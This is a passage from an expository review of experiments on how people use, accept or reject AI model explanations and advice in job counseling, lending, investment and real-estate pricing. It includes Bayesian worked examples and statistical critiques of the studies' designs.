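The 2022 analysis also counted a feature as a match whether the explanation said it raised or lowered the risk. For example, college is on the list of features that led counselors to lower a rating. If an explanation listed college as raising a graduate's risk, and the counselor then lowered the high rating, the analysis counted college as support for the counselor's belief. The later paper treats the same line of the explanation as a conflict.

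### Six centers and one disputed feature

The p-values in both papers make the evidence look stronger than it is. The researchers wanted to assign explanations to individual counselors, but technical limitations allowed them to randomize only whole centers. If the three chosen centers differed from the others for any other reason, such as the local job market or a manager's habits, that difference would affect thousands of decisions at once. Wan and colleagues treat the 5,728 decisions as independent and mention no correction for grouping by center.

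There are only 20 ways to choose three centers out of six. Even if the actual choice produced the largest drop in accuracy of all 20, a drop that large would happen by chance one time in 20, and a gap of the same size in either direction would happen one time in ten. A test based on how the researchers assigned the explanations could therefore never reach the usual two-sided threshold of 0.05, let alone the 0.001 in the 2022 paper. The paper's randomization test reshuffles individual decisions instead of centers.

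The two groups of counselors didn't detectably differ in age, education, gender or years of service. They did differ in how many people they saw each month (p = 0.04), which could affect how carefully they made decisions. Wan and colleagues argue that differences between centers are unlikely to explain their confidence results, because the effect grew as the gap in matching features grew. The accuracy results can't show a similar pattern, because college was either on the list or not.

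*Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) used a stronger design in a similar setting. In the Swiss canton of Fribourg, 86 caseworkers received a prediction of how long a person would stay unemployed for a randomly chosen half of their cases, 3,183 job seekers in all. Each caseworker had cases with and without predictions, so differences between offices or caseworkers could not explain the results. The researchers also asked for the caseworker's own estimate before showing the prediction, so they didn't have to guess it from later decisions. But the caseworkers saw only the prediction, not the features behind it, so the experiment can't show how they would respond to an explanation they disagreed with.

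In the Portuguese experiment, all the evidence about conflict also depends on one feature, college. Cases with college on the list differ from the rest in many other ways, because graduates have different jobs, savings and prospects. The comparison with the control group removes these differences only if they were about the same in both sets of centers. Repeating the analysis with a feature that nobody disputed, such as leaving a job by mutual agreement, would help check this. If listing that feature lowered accuracy too, conflict would not be the reason. Wan and colleagues report no such check.

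The researchers also pooled the beliefs of all 77 control-group counselors and attributed the pooled beliefs to the 79 who saw explanations. Some of those 79 may have agreed with the model about college, so the explanation would not have conflicted with their beliefs. If the theory is right, including them probably made the estimated harm too small. A study could test this by asking counselors for their beliefs in advance and checking whether the harm was limited to those who disagreed with the model.

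Across the experiment as a whole, explanations seem to have made little difference. An earlier report on the project, *Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs* (Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues, 2021), found a small positive effect on confidence and a negligible effect on the quality of decisions. This doesn't contradict the later paper. The six centers handled 44,882 registrations during the experiment, so if counselors ran the model once per registration, only about one in eight predictions (5,728) were high-risk. Harm in some of those cases could easily disappear in the average. But the striking result comes from a subgroup, and researchers who examine enough subgroups will find some large effects by chance.

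### Were the counselors wrong about college?

Wan and colleagues say that acting on the conflict made decisions worse during the experiment, but they don't conclude from the drop in accuracy that the counselors' belief was simply mistaken. They accept that in other settings people may know something useful that the model doesn't, and that a conflict could then improve decisions. They add that an organization can't tell in advance whether a conflict will help or hurt.

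The control group's results hint that the counselors did know something. The second regression doesn't give an overall level of accuracy, but the pattern is easier to see with an invented one. Suppose that control-group counselors were right 70 percent of the time when they kept a high rating and college was not on the list. The other figures then follow from the coefficients, for people with the same risk score who registered in the same quarter:

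| | College not listed | College listed |
|---|---|---|
| Control group, rating kept | 70.0% | 69.1% |
| Control group, rating overridden | 26.7% | 53.5% |
| Explanations shown, rating kept | 67.6% | 61.8% |
| Explanations shown, rating overridden | 29.0% | 34.3% |

Lowering a high rating is better than keeping it only if the change is right more than half the time. In most cases, these counselors would have done better to leave the rating alone. But when college would have been on the list, overrides in the control group were right slightly more than half the time. If the starting figure were below about 66 percent instead of 70, they would have been right slightly less than half the time. Whatever the starting figure, control-group overrides were about 27 points more accurate in these cases than in others.

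So when counselors saw no explanation, their doubts about the model's high risk ratings for graduates may have had some value. They may have overridden the model only for graduates whose prospects looked good in other ways, while counselors who saw college listed as a reason for high risk may have reacted to that reason alone. This is a guess, and differences between the centers could also have caused the pattern.

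Evidence from other employment services offers some support for the idea that counselors have information that a model lacks. Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn (2024) found in *Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling* that counselors in Flanders appear to have valuable private information. In Fribourg, both caseworkers and the algorithm predicted poorly how long people would stay unemployed, but the caseworkers' own estimates explained 3.3 percent of the variation, compared with less than 1 percent for the algorithm.

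An explanation could also discourage people from using what they know. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) describes an online experiment in which 752 people screened résumés with an AI's help. The researchers told them that they had one piece of information about each candidate that the AI lacked. Seeing the AI's reasoning made people trust the AI more and use their own information less. The job counselors seem to have had a different problem, since they lost the most accuracy when they rejected the model's rating.

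The pandemic makes the counselors' belief even harder to judge. Even people who registered in October 2019 would not have reached a year of unemployment until October 2020, months after COVID-19 had shut down much of the economy. In Portugal, the long-term unemployed made up 43.4 percent of all unemployed people in 2021, 10.1 points more than in 2020, according to the national statistics office's *Monthly Statistical Bulletin, february 2022* (INE, 2022).

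When more people stay unemployed, high-risk predictions come true more often, so a counselor who lowers them is wrong more often. A graduate who would have found work within months in a normal year might have waited much longer in 2020. The pandemic affected both groups of centers, so it can't by itself explain the difference between them. But if explanations led counselors to act more readily on an optimistic view of graduates, they did so when optimism was unusually likely to be wrong. The regressions adjust for the quarter in which a person registered, but this doesn't account for a change that affected graduates differently from other people.

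Support from the service could also make an accurate rating look wrong. Suppose a counselor keeps a graduate's high risk rating and arranges extra training, and the graduate finds a job in eight months. The rating would count as an error in the data, although it may be the reason the graduate got the job. The asthma patients in the pneumonia data posed a similar problem, because good care hid the danger they were in.

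The Swiss experiment shows that this concern is realistic. Caseworkers who saw a prediction of short unemployment were more likely to arrange a second meeting within a month, and those job seekers left unemployment sooner. Wan and colleagues don't report what help people received after their ratings, so some of the apparent loss of accuracy among kept ratings could have occurred because the help worked.

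The counselors could not find out whether they were right about college. The service gave them no feedback on their ratings, and the experiment lasted nine months, while long-term unemployment takes at least twelve to confirm. A counselor who wrongly lowered a graduate's rating in October could have kept making the same mistake until June. Wan and colleagues propose four changes for settling such disagreements, one of which is feedback on outcomes.

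## Do people revise a belief that an explanation contradicts?

Wan and colleagues inferred the job counselors' beliefs about college from their decisions, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations changed anyone's mind. Other researchers have measured people's beliefs before and after they saw an explanation or an AI's advice. To tell whether those people changed their minds too little or too much, we need some idea of how much they should have.

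### How much should a contradiction change a belief?

Bayes' rule is the standard answer. Suppose the loan officer sees an explanation, $E$, that lists long tenure as lowering the risk of default. Let $H$ be the claim that long tenure really does lower the risk. Then

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\neg H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the officer's odds on $H$ before seeing the explanation. The last fraction is how many times more likely this explanation would be if $H$ were true than if it were false, which depends on how reliable the explanation is.

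*Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2021) compares several Bayesian models of sources that may be unreliable. In one, by Bovens and Hartmann, a reliable source reports the truth and an unreliable one answers at random. Suppose the officer thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the explanation is reliable, and that an unreliable one would have a 50 percent chance of listing tenure as lowering the risk. The chance of seeing this explanation is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 if $H$ is true and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if it is false, so seeing it multiplies the officer's odds on $H$ by four.

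| Belief in $H$ before | Belief in $H$ after | Belief that the explanation is reliable (60% before) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 13% |
| 40% | 73% | 55% |
| 50% | 80% | 60% |
| 95% | 99% | 74% |

An officer who mildly doubts $H$ comes to believe it, but one who was nearly sure that $H$ is false barely revises that belief and mostly concludes that the explanation is unreliable. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) studies how people use a source to judge a claim and also use the claim to judge the source.

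Someone who dismisses an explanation that contradicts a firm belief may therefore be reasoning well. The officer's mistake could have come earlier, in becoming 95 percent sure from a dozen sad cases.

When a belief is a quantity, such as the number of points tenure adds to the risk, researchers often use a simpler model, which DeGroot proposed in 1974:

$$\text{posterior} = a \times \text{prior} + (1 - a) \times \text{explanation}$$

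In the earlier example, the officer thought that twenty years in one job added 6 points to an applicant's risk, and the explanation showed −5. With $a = 0.7$, the officer's new belief would be 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × (−5) = 2.7 points. The officer would still think tenure raises the risk, but by less than half as much.

A Bayesian would also take a weighted average if both sources of uncertainty followed a bell curve. The weight on the prior would then be

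$$a = \frac{1/\sigma_{\text{prior}}^2}{1/\sigma_{\text{prior}}^2 + 1/\sigma_{\text{expl}}^2}$$

where each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation. If the officer's belief could easily be off by 2 points and the explanation by 3, then $a$ is about 0.69. The weight depends on how certain each side is, and it stays the same whether the two agree or disagree. This makes it a useful test. If people give an explanation more weight when they already agree with it, either they are biased or they are using the agreement to judge its reliability.

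### How explanations strengthened a mistaken belief

*Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) reports two experiments on whether explanations change what people believe about features. In the first, 607 people recruited online played an investment game. An investor starts with 10 units of money and can keep them or invest them with a borrower. If the borrower repays, the investor ends up with 20 units, and otherwise with nothing. The borrowers were real people who had decided in an earlier study whether to repay.

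The investors saw ten traits of each borrower, including competitiveness, patience and agreeableness. They made decisions in three stages:

- In Stage I, they decided on 10 borrowers without help.
- In Stage II, they decided on 20 new borrowers with an AI's prediction of whether each would repay. One group also saw LIME explanations, with colored bars for how much each trait raised or lowered the predicted chance of repayment.
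- In Stage III, they decided on the original 10 borrowers again, in random order and without help.

They received no feedback along the way. The table shows how often they made the more profitable choice:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stage I (no aid) | 60.3% | 60.7% |
| Stage II (with aid) | 63.1% | 57.5% |
| Stage III (aid removed) | 62.7% | 56.5% |

The AI's predictions were right about 69 percent of the time. People who saw only the predictions improved slightly, while people who also saw explanations did worse than they had on their own. The gap between the groups was still about six points after they stopped receiving the AI's help.

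Much of the damage involved competitiveness. In Stage I, people invested with 56.3 percent of the most competitive borrowers and 69.5 percent of the others. Their suspicion was unfounded, because the most competitive borrowers repaid 77.4 percent of the time and the others 79.8 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the explanations also presented high competitiveness as strong evidence against repayment. People who saw them gave the trait far more weight in Stage II, and still gave it more than twice its original weight in Stage III.

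Some very competitive borrowers had a favorable prediction because their other traits outweighed their competitiveness. People with explanations overruled 46.5 percent of those predictions, compared with 21.2 percent for people without. Nearly all of these overrides must have been mistakes, because in both groups the share of right decisions equaled the share of predictions that people followed, which would happen if practically all of these borrowers repaid.

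In this experiment, explanations did harm when they confirmed a belief, whereas the job counselors became less accurate when the explanation contradicted their beliefs. People in both experiments may have given too much weight to one line of the explanation and too little to the overall prediction.

In Stage I the investors relied most on agreeableness, but the explanations showed that it had almost no influence on the prediction. The investors cut its weight by 45 percent while they could see the explanations, then returned to roughly the original weight in Stage III. Bauer and colleagues conclude that people reinforce beliefs that explanations confirm and keep those that explanations contradict. This is thin evidence for a general rule because only one trait was contradicted and the researchers inferred people's beliefs from their investments.

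The loss of accuracy also depends on the game's unusually high repayment rate. Nearly four in five borrowers repaid, so someone who invested every time would have beaten the AI. More caution was bound to lower people's scores, and the explanations made them more cautious. In Stage II, people with explanations invested with 57.5 percent of the borrowers who repaid, compared with 64.6 percent for the other group. If most borrowers had kept the money, the same caution might have raised scores. The change in how people weighed competitiveness doesn't depend on the repayment rate in this way.

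### What real-estate experts learned from SHAP

In their second experiment, Bauer and colleagues directly asked 153 German real-estate professionals, who had worked in the industry for an average of 13.8 years, what they believed. The participants estimated prices per square meter for apartments that differed only in the city (Frankfurt or Cologne), whether there was a balcony, and the share of Green party voters in the district.

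Each expert first used sliders to enter how many euros each feature added to or subtracted from the price of each of four apartments. They then estimated the prices of eight other apartments, either without help, with an AI's predictions, or with predictions and SHAP values. Finally, they repeated the slider task for the original four.

The experts' beliefs about a feature changed by an average of €166 without help, €165 with predictions alone, and €299 with SHAP values. The predictions contained indirect evidence about the features, but the experts seem to have learned from it only when they were shown each feature's contribution.

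Bauer and colleagues then estimated how much weight the experts who saw SHAP values gave to those values and to their own prior beliefs. They counted an explanation as agreeing with a belief if both had the same sign.

| | Weight on prior | Weight on SHAP in conflict | Weight on SHAP in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All beliefs | 0.492 | 0.303 | 0.469 |
| Confident beliefs | 0.496 | 0.145 | 0.446 |

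Take an apartment in a district with many Green voters, where SHAP attributes €650 of the predicted price to that feature. This is close to the real average in the experiment. One expert starts out thinking that Green voters lower the price by €400, and another thinks they raise it by €400. Leaving out the regression's other terms, we get:

| Expert | Calculation | New belief |
|---|---|---|
| Disagrees with SHAP | 0.492 × (−400) + 0.303 × 650 | €0 |
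| Agrees with SHAP | 0.492 × 400 + 0.469 × 650 | +€502 |
| Disagrees, and is confident | 0.496 × (−400) + 0.145 × 650 | −€104 |
| Agrees, and is confident | 0.496 × 400 + 0.446 × 650 | +€488 |

These experts were willing to revise a belief that an explanation contradicted. The typical expert who disagreed gave up the belief entirely, and the confident one kept about a quarter of it. They would have revised it further if they had given SHAP the same weight as when they agreed with it. At that weight, 0.469, the typical expert who disagreed would have ended at +€108.

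Some of this movement would have happened without the explanation. The two weights sum to about 0.8 in the conflict case, rather than to 1 as they would in a simple weighted average. People don't enter exactly the same number twice, and extreme answers tend to be milder the second time. Among experts who had no help, the weight on the prior was 0.782, so a belief of −€400 would have moved to about −€313.

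Bauer and colleagues worry that explanations could widen the differences between people who start with opposite beliefs, such as recruiters who do and don't discriminate against women. Their estimates suggest a milder problem. In our example, the two experts started €800 apart and ended about €500 apart. Equal weights would have brought them within about €400 of each other, so the asymmetry slowed their convergence but didn't drive them further apart. Beliefs can still become more extreme when an explanation shows a stronger relation than the person already believed in, as happened with competitiveness.

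### Was this confirmation bias?

Bauer and colleagues attribute the unequal weights to confirmation bias. They cite *First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999), which models people who sometimes misread new evidence as support for what they already think. In this model, such people become overconfident and can end up almost certain of something false.

This may well describe the experts, but the experiment doesn't rule out a more charitable account. A Bayesian gives the explanation equal weight in both cases only if its reliability is known. The experts had no feedback on how good the AI was, so they could reasonably have treated a surprising SHAP value as a sign that the AI was unreliable, like the officer in the first row of the Bayesian table. Researchers could distinguish the two accounts by asking experts how reliable they thought each explanation was. If people discounted a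 contradicting explanation but still rated it as reliable, bias would better account for their behavior.

The role of confidence is uncertain. The extra weight for agreement was 0.301 for confident beliefs (p < 0.01) and 0.107 for less confident ones (not significant). But the difference between the two is only about 1.6 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. All of these figures come from about 59 experts, who each supplied 12 pairs of beliefs.

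### How a belief about Frankfurt changed prices in Chemnitz

At the end of the experiment, each expert estimated the price of one more apartment without help. The apartment was in Chemnitz, a mid-sized city in eastern Germany with a very different housing market. The researchers had not trained the AI on any data from Chemnitz.

| Average estimate per square meter | No aid | Prediction only | Prediction and SHAP |
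|---|---|---|---|
| Few Green voters in the district | €4,752 | €5,141 | €3,140 |
| Many Green voters in the district | €5,231 | €4,600 | €6,092 |
| Difference | +€479 | −€541 | +€2,952 |

Experts who had seen SHAP values priced Chemnitz apartments as if Green voters mattered a great deal there too, even though real-estate professionals would normally know that eastern and western cities differ. The effect came mainly from the experts who had changed their beliefs about Green voters the most.

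The size of the effect is hard to believe, though its direction is more credible. In Frankfurt and Cologne, the SHAP values for many and few Green voters differed by about €1,265, less than half of the difference in the Chemnitz estimates. Each expert priced only one Chemnitz apartment, so each average probably comes from 30 people or fewer. The result for districts with many Green voters was also only weakly significant (p < 0.1). Although the spillover changed the price estimates, Bauer and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the three groups.

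### When advice contradicts a near-certain guess

An experiment from July 2026 seems to point the other way. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 people 160 photos of faces each and asked them to estimate the probability that the person in each photo was over 21. (DGP stands for data-generating process, here the unknown way the AI arrives at its advice.) After each estimate, participants saw an AI's recommendation, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21," and could revise their estimate.

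People changed their estimates most when the advice contradicted an extreme initial estimate. The table compares their average final estimates with those implied by Bayes' rule. I calculated the Bayesian figures from the AI's actual error rates, assuming that its mistakes are unrelated to the participants' mistakes.

| First estimate that the person is over 21 | Recommendation | Bayesian final estimate | Average final estimate |
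|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Over 21 | 7% | 32% |
| About 45% | Over 21 | 69% | About 53% |
| About 55% | Under 21 | 23% | About 47% |
| 97.6% | Under 21 | 91% | 78% |

One piece of fallible advice hardly changes a Bayesian's estimate if they are almost certain, but changes it a lot if they are undecided. The participants did the opposite. When the advice agreed with an estimate of 90 percent or more, they changed the estimate by less than one percentage point on average.

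A variant of the weighted average fits this behavior much better than Bayes' rule. In this variant, people leave their estimate alone if the advice agrees with it, and otherwise move it part of the way toward 50 percent. With one adjustable number, the variant captured 91 percent of the predictable variation in the combined data, while a flexible version of Bayes' rule with three adjustable numbers captured 42 percent. But Kovach and colleagues found that the flexible Bayesian model fitted 38 percent of participants better than a more adaptable version of the variant did.

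The researchers told half of the participants how accurate the AI was, including how often it was right about people over and under 21. This made little difference to how they revised their estimates.

These results conflict less with Bauer and colleagues' than they seem to, because people can revise a belief a lot after a contradiction and still give the contradiction less weight than they would give to agreement. In the apartment example, the expert who disagreed with SHAP moved by €400 and the one who agreed moved by only about €100, because the one who disagreed started much further from SHAP's figure. The AI in the face experiment gave no number to move toward, so we can't calculate the weight people gave it in the same way.

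An extreme estimate also doesn't necessarily reflect a firm belief. Participants typically took about four seconds to judge a face, so someone who dragged a slider to 2 percent may not have been 98 percent sure. Participants who reported more confidence in their own judgments gave the AI's advice less weight, which fits the pattern among the real-estate experts.

### Small changes, or no change at all

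Average changes can also hide differences between individuals. Participants in the face experiment left 78.6 percent of their estimates unchanged, so the averages combine many people who didn't revise their estimates with a few who revised them a lot.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used an AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 answers, participants learned whether the AI had been right and reported how likely they thought it was to be right in future. The experiment measured beliefs about the AI's accuracy, not beliefs about features.

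The Bayesian benchmark treats a prior belief as if it came from $S$ imagined past cases. After $c$ right answers and $f$ wrong ones, a prior $p_0$ becomes

$$p = \frac{S p_0 + c}{S + c + f}$$

With $p_0$ = 70 percent and $S$ = 10, one wrong answer should lower the belief to 7/11, or 63.6 percent. Participants revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as this benchmark. Their beliefs also carried over between tasks, as the experts' beliefs about Green voters did. A belief that was 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted a starting belief 3 to 4 points higher in the next.

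A drop of half the expected 6.4 points could mean that everyone moved by 3.2 points, or that half of the people moved by 6.4 and the rest didn't move. In August 2026, the same researchers reanalyzed the data to separate these possibilities in *The Belief Update Gate*. They found that 67.3 percent of reports didn't change at all. For every point the benchmark required, people moved 0.49 points across all reports and 0.95 points among the reports that changed.

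That second figure doesn't prove that people who change their reports are good Bayesians, because the researchers selected those reports for having changed. An unchanged report doesn't prove that the person's belief stayed the same either, since people may round their answers, get tired of the slider, or not bother to enter a small change. But the people who never changed their reports had room to improve. Their reported beliefs were off by 29.5 points at both the start and the end of a task, while everyone else's error fell from 30.5 points to 21.1.

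How often people keep a belief unchanged also varies a lot between settings. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), people read an AI's responses to fact-checking and opinion questions, and only 22.1 percent of beliefs stayed exactly the same.

The estimates from the real-estate experts are ambiguous in the same way. The weight of 0.145 for confident beliefs that conflicted with the explanation might mean that every expert moved a little toward the SHAP value, or that about one in seven adopted it and the rest ignored it. Bauer and colleagues' regression doesn't distinguish these cases. If most experts ignored the explanation, a company would need to get them to consider it. If they all considered it and moved slightly, better evidence that the explanation is reliable might help more.

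### Why advice and explanations may work differently

A recommendation concerns one case, so someone can accept that the person in a photo is probably over 21 without changing any general belief about how age shows in a face. An explanation that attributes €650 to Green voters appears to describe a rule, which people can apply to the next apartment or the next city. This would explain why the experts learned about features from SHAP but not from predictions alone. It also makes contradictions harder to accept, since the expert may have to rethink many past judgments instead of one.

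An explanation also lets people accept one part of a model's output and reject another. The investors could take competitiveness as confirmation of their suspicion and disregard the favorable prediction. Given just a recommendation, they could have accepted or rejected it only as a whole.

Reasons that a person disputes can also make the advice less believable. An officer who sees only "low risk" may assume that the model has detected something useful. That assumption is harder to keep once the officer sees long tenure among the reasons and remembers the factory. In the Bayesian example, a strong prior belief made the same explanation count as evidence that the explanation was unreliable.

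Written explanations might have the opposite effect, because a fluent argument can persuade people even when it is wrong. Spillner and colleagues tested written explanations of feature contributions. When people with no experience of AI disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 76.7 percent of the time if it was right and 73.3 percent if it was wrong. For people with AI experience, the figures were 51.1 and 36.9 percent. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), a study of news classification, an AI's written explanations raised people's confidence even when its answer differed from the reference label. Neither study measured beliefs about individual features, so people may have accepted the answer without adopting the reasons.

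Kovach and colleagues suggest that explaining a recommendation might bring people closer to Bayes' rule, but they didn't test this. An experiment could test it by showing people the recommendation and then the explanation, and asking after each what they believe about the case and the disputed feature.

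## Why does a person need prior beliefs to catch a model's mistakes?

A loan officer who sees "tenure −5" can dispute it only if they already believe something about tenure. A new employee with no views on lending would have nothing to compare it with. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) argues formally that a person who knows nothing about a task can use an explanation to learn how the model behaves, but not to find out where it is wrong.

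### Three things a person might understand

The argument uses three functions, each of which takes the facts of a case, $X$:

- The true boundary, $f$, gives the right answer, $Y$. For loans, it separates applicants who will repay from those who will default.
- The model's boundary, $g$, gives the model's prediction, $\hat{Y}$.
- Model error, $z$, is 1 if the prediction differs from the right answer and 0 if it doesn't.

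$$z(X) = \mathbb{1}[f(X) \neq g(X)]$$

The officer has beliefs about what the applicant will do ($f^H$), what the model will predict ($g^H$) and whether that prediction is wrong ($z^H$). Researchers measure understanding by how often each belief is correct. When there are only two possible answers, anyone who knows the prediction and whether it is wrong also knows the right answer, so an officer who could always spot the model's errors would never make a mistake.

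Whatever else the person knows or believes about the task is intuition, $H$. It includes prior beliefs about features, and it can be mistaken.

### Why an explanation can't expose errors by itself

Chen, Feng and colleagues draw these quantities as a diagram, in which an arrow means that one thing helps determine another. The argument then takes four steps:

1. The facts of the case determine the prediction through $g$. They are linked to the right answer through $f$.
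2. The person's three judgments depend on the facts and on intuition. The diagram leaves open which judgment comes first. The officer might expect a default and conclude that the model is wrong, or distrust the model and therefore expect a default.
3. An operator called "show" represents putting something on the screen. Applying it to the prediction makes the person's idea of the prediction equal to the prediction itself, and deletes all other arrows into that idea, since nobody has to guess any more.
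4. An explanation, $E$, gets an arrow from $g$ but none from $f$, because methods such as SHAP and LIME use only the model and the case.

It follows that, for anyone who knows the facts and the model, the explanation adds nothing about the right answer:

$$P(Y \mid X, g, E) = P(Y \mid X, g)$$

If the screen hides the prediction, an explanation can still help the person guess it, because both come from $g$. Baer and colleagues tested something close to this with their jagged curves, where nobody had useful background knowledge. When the explanations were fully correct, some participants predicted the AI's answers well above chance, but others did not. Once the screen shows the prediction, the person no longer needs to guess it.

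An alien who reads no human language might have to sort news articles by topic with a model's help. If an explanation highlights "basketball" as the reason for the label "sports," the alien can learn that the model associates this string of symbols with that label, but can't tell whether the association is sensible. The alien's best policy is to accept every prediction, so the alien and the model together can't be more accurate than the model alone.

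A person can tell a news article's topic by reading it, so they can spot a model's wrong label without any explanation. The argument matters most for tasks like lending, where nobody knows the answer in advance.

For those tasks, intuition can make an explanation useful in two ways. A person may know that a feature is irrelevant, as when a model uses race to predict whether someone will commit another crime. Or they may know that a feature has the opposite effect, as when the model counts education as a reason to expect another crime. In both cases, the person can catch the mistake only after an explanation shows how the model uses the feature. An explanation might also teach the person something new. One model treated the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake hotel review, which makes sense because people inventing a stay in Chicago tend to name the city but not specific streets.

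### Which assumptions matter?

The argument has a gap because the equation compares the explanation with complete knowledge of the model, which the new employee doesn't have. Suppose the model labels 100 applicants "will default," and accurately gives 60 of them a 90 percent risk and the other 40 a 60 percent risk. It will be wrong about 6 applicants in the first group and 16 in the second.

An employee who sees only the label would expect each of these predictions to have a 22 percent chance of being wrong. If an explanation lists contributions that add up to the risk, the employee can see which predictions have a 40 percent chance of being wrong. The employee then understands the model's errors better, without needing any beliefs about lending. However, even these predictions are more likely to be right than wrong, so the employee should still accept all 100 and will be right 78 times,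 the same as the model. The employee can't do better alone, but could ask a colleague to check the 40 doubtful predictions. If the screen already displays the risk, the explanation doesn't add even this advantage.

The argument also assumes that the explanation comes from the model alone. Chen, Feng and colleagues suggest adding information about errors, such as that the model is 90 percent accurate when "Chicago" is an important feature, which even the alien could use. Someone who learns the true outcome after each decision could also gradually work out which explanations tend to accompany mistakes, though by then they would know something about the task.

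A third assumption is that people make good use of what they see. In practice, people often ignore a model that is better than they are, and anything that persuades them to follow it could raise their accuracy. A gain in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that people used the explanation to find mistakes. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reanalyzed an experiment on fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words LIME picked out raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7. Random highlights contain no information about the model, so perhaps they just made people read more carefully or take the AI more seriously.

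Explanations can help people who fall between the alien, who can't use them, and the ideal decision-maker Guo and colleagues use as a benchmark, who doesn't need them. These people know something about the task but can't extract everything from the facts. According to Guo and colleagues, they could judge a prediction by checking whether the listed contributions fit their own beliefs. Someone with no information about the task or the model would need more direct information, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

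### What happened when researchers hid the features' names

Chen, Feng and colleagues tried to remove people's intuitions in an experiment with 242 Americans. Each participant predicted whether each of eight people earned more or less than $50,000 a year. The profiles listed only education and age. Each person was either 23 to 26 with a master's degree or 46 to 49 with a middle-school education, so the two features always pointed to opposite answers. The researchers wrote the "AI" predictions themselves and highlighted one feature as the reason for each.

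One group of 106 participants saw the features only as "feature A" and "feature B," with values between 0 and 1. The other 136 saw the real names and first answered questions about their beliefs. Of these, 70 thought that income rises with both age and education, and that education matters more.

People agreed with 70.6 percent of the predictions when the names were hidden and 54.3 percent when they weren't (p < 0.001). The table breaks this down by what the AI predicted for the young person with a master's degree. The older person always got the opposite prediction.

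| Prediction for the young graduate | Highlighted reason | Agreement, names shown (70 people with both beliefs) | Agreement, names hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above $50,000 | Education | 90.7% | 75.5% |
| Above $50,000 | Age | 83.6% | 62.7% |
| Below $50,000 | Age | 25.0% | 79.7% |
| Below $50,000 | Education | 22.1% | 64.6% |

The paper's appendix seems to list standard deviations instead of agreement rates for the group with hidden names. The last column converts them back to agreement rates, which average exactly the reported 70.64 percent.

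The overall gap between the groups depends on the mix of predictions. Half of the predictions contradicted what someone who believes in education would expect. The 70 believers accepted only 24 percent of these, compared with 72 percent among the people who saw no names. But they accepted 87 percent of the predictions that fitted their beliefs, compared with 69 percent in the other group. The believers' views made them more selective, as the theory requires. If enough of the predictions had fitted those views, the believers would have agreed with the AI more often than the other group did.

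Comparing rows with the same prediction but different reasons shows the effect of the explanation alone. Among the 70 believers, agreement with the prediction they expected was seven percentage points lower when the highlighted reason was age (p = 0.017), a difference of ten decisions out of 140. For the prediction they didn't expect, agreement differed by only three points between the two reasons. Changing the prediction from the one they expected to the one they didn't lowered agreement by about 60 points, a far larger effect than changing the reason.

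Hiding the names also didn't remove every intuition. People in that group agreed with 78 percent of predictions in which a high value of the highlighted feature went with a high income, or a low value with a low income, but with only 64 percent when the relation was reversed. They seem to have assumed that higher values go with higher incomes.

The researchers invented the profiles, so there were no right answers, and the experiment can't show whether people who rejected a prediction had caught a mistake. The researchers present it as an illustration of how to use their theory, not as a direct test of it.

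### How good a warning is a conflict?

A conflict helps a person catch errors only if it occurs more often when the model is wrong. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a disputed prediction is wrong:

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{conflict})}{P(\text{right} \mid \text{conflict})} = \frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})} \times \frac{P(\text{conflict} \mid \text{wrong})}{P(\text{conflict} \mid \text{right})}$$

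Suppose the loan model is wrong 25 percent of the time. The table describes four officers with different beliefs:

| Share of wrong predictions disputed | Share of right predictions disputed | Chance that a disputed prediction is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 67% |
| 60% | 30% | 40% |
| 40% | 40% | 25% |
| 20% | 40% | 14% |

Only the first officer should override every disputed prediction. A prediction the second officer disputes is more likely to be wrong, but most of the disputed predictions are still right, so the officer should check them rather than reject them. For the third officer, a conflict gives no information about whether the model is wrong. The fourth officer's beliefs are so misleading that a dispute is a reason to trust the model more.

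With this model, overriding reduces errors only if conflicts are more than three times as common among wrong predictions as among right ones. If the model were wrong 10 percent of the time, conflicts would have to be more than nine times as common. An officer whose beliefs stay the same therefore has less and less reason to override as the bank's models improve.

### How people find reasons to reject advice

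In the think-aloud study by Chen, Liao and colleagues, 13 participants predicted incomes and another 13 guessed people's professions from online biographies. Each participant first decided 16 cases alone, then saw the same cases again with the model's predictions, six of which were wrong, and talked through their reasoning. Eight of the cases came with LIME explanations, and the other eight came with the two most similar cases from the training data, each shown with the model's prediction and the true answer.

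The researchers identified three ways in which intuition led people to reject the AI's prediction:

- They had a strong sense of the right answer and it differed from the AI's, like the participant who knew what truck drivers earn.
- They disputed how the explanation treated a feature. With examples, this meant deciding that a supposedly similar person wasn't similar in the ways that matter.
- They saw signs that the AI was unreliable, such as wrong predictions for the similar cases.

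Examples raised accuracy to about 71 percent on both tasks, above both the AI (62.5 percent) and the participants alone (61 percent for incomes and 60 for professions). LIME explanations made no detectable difference overall. The table combines the two tasks:

| AI's prediction | Person's first answer | Final answer right, LIME | Final answer right, examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 13 of 31 (42%) | 24 of 38 (63%) |
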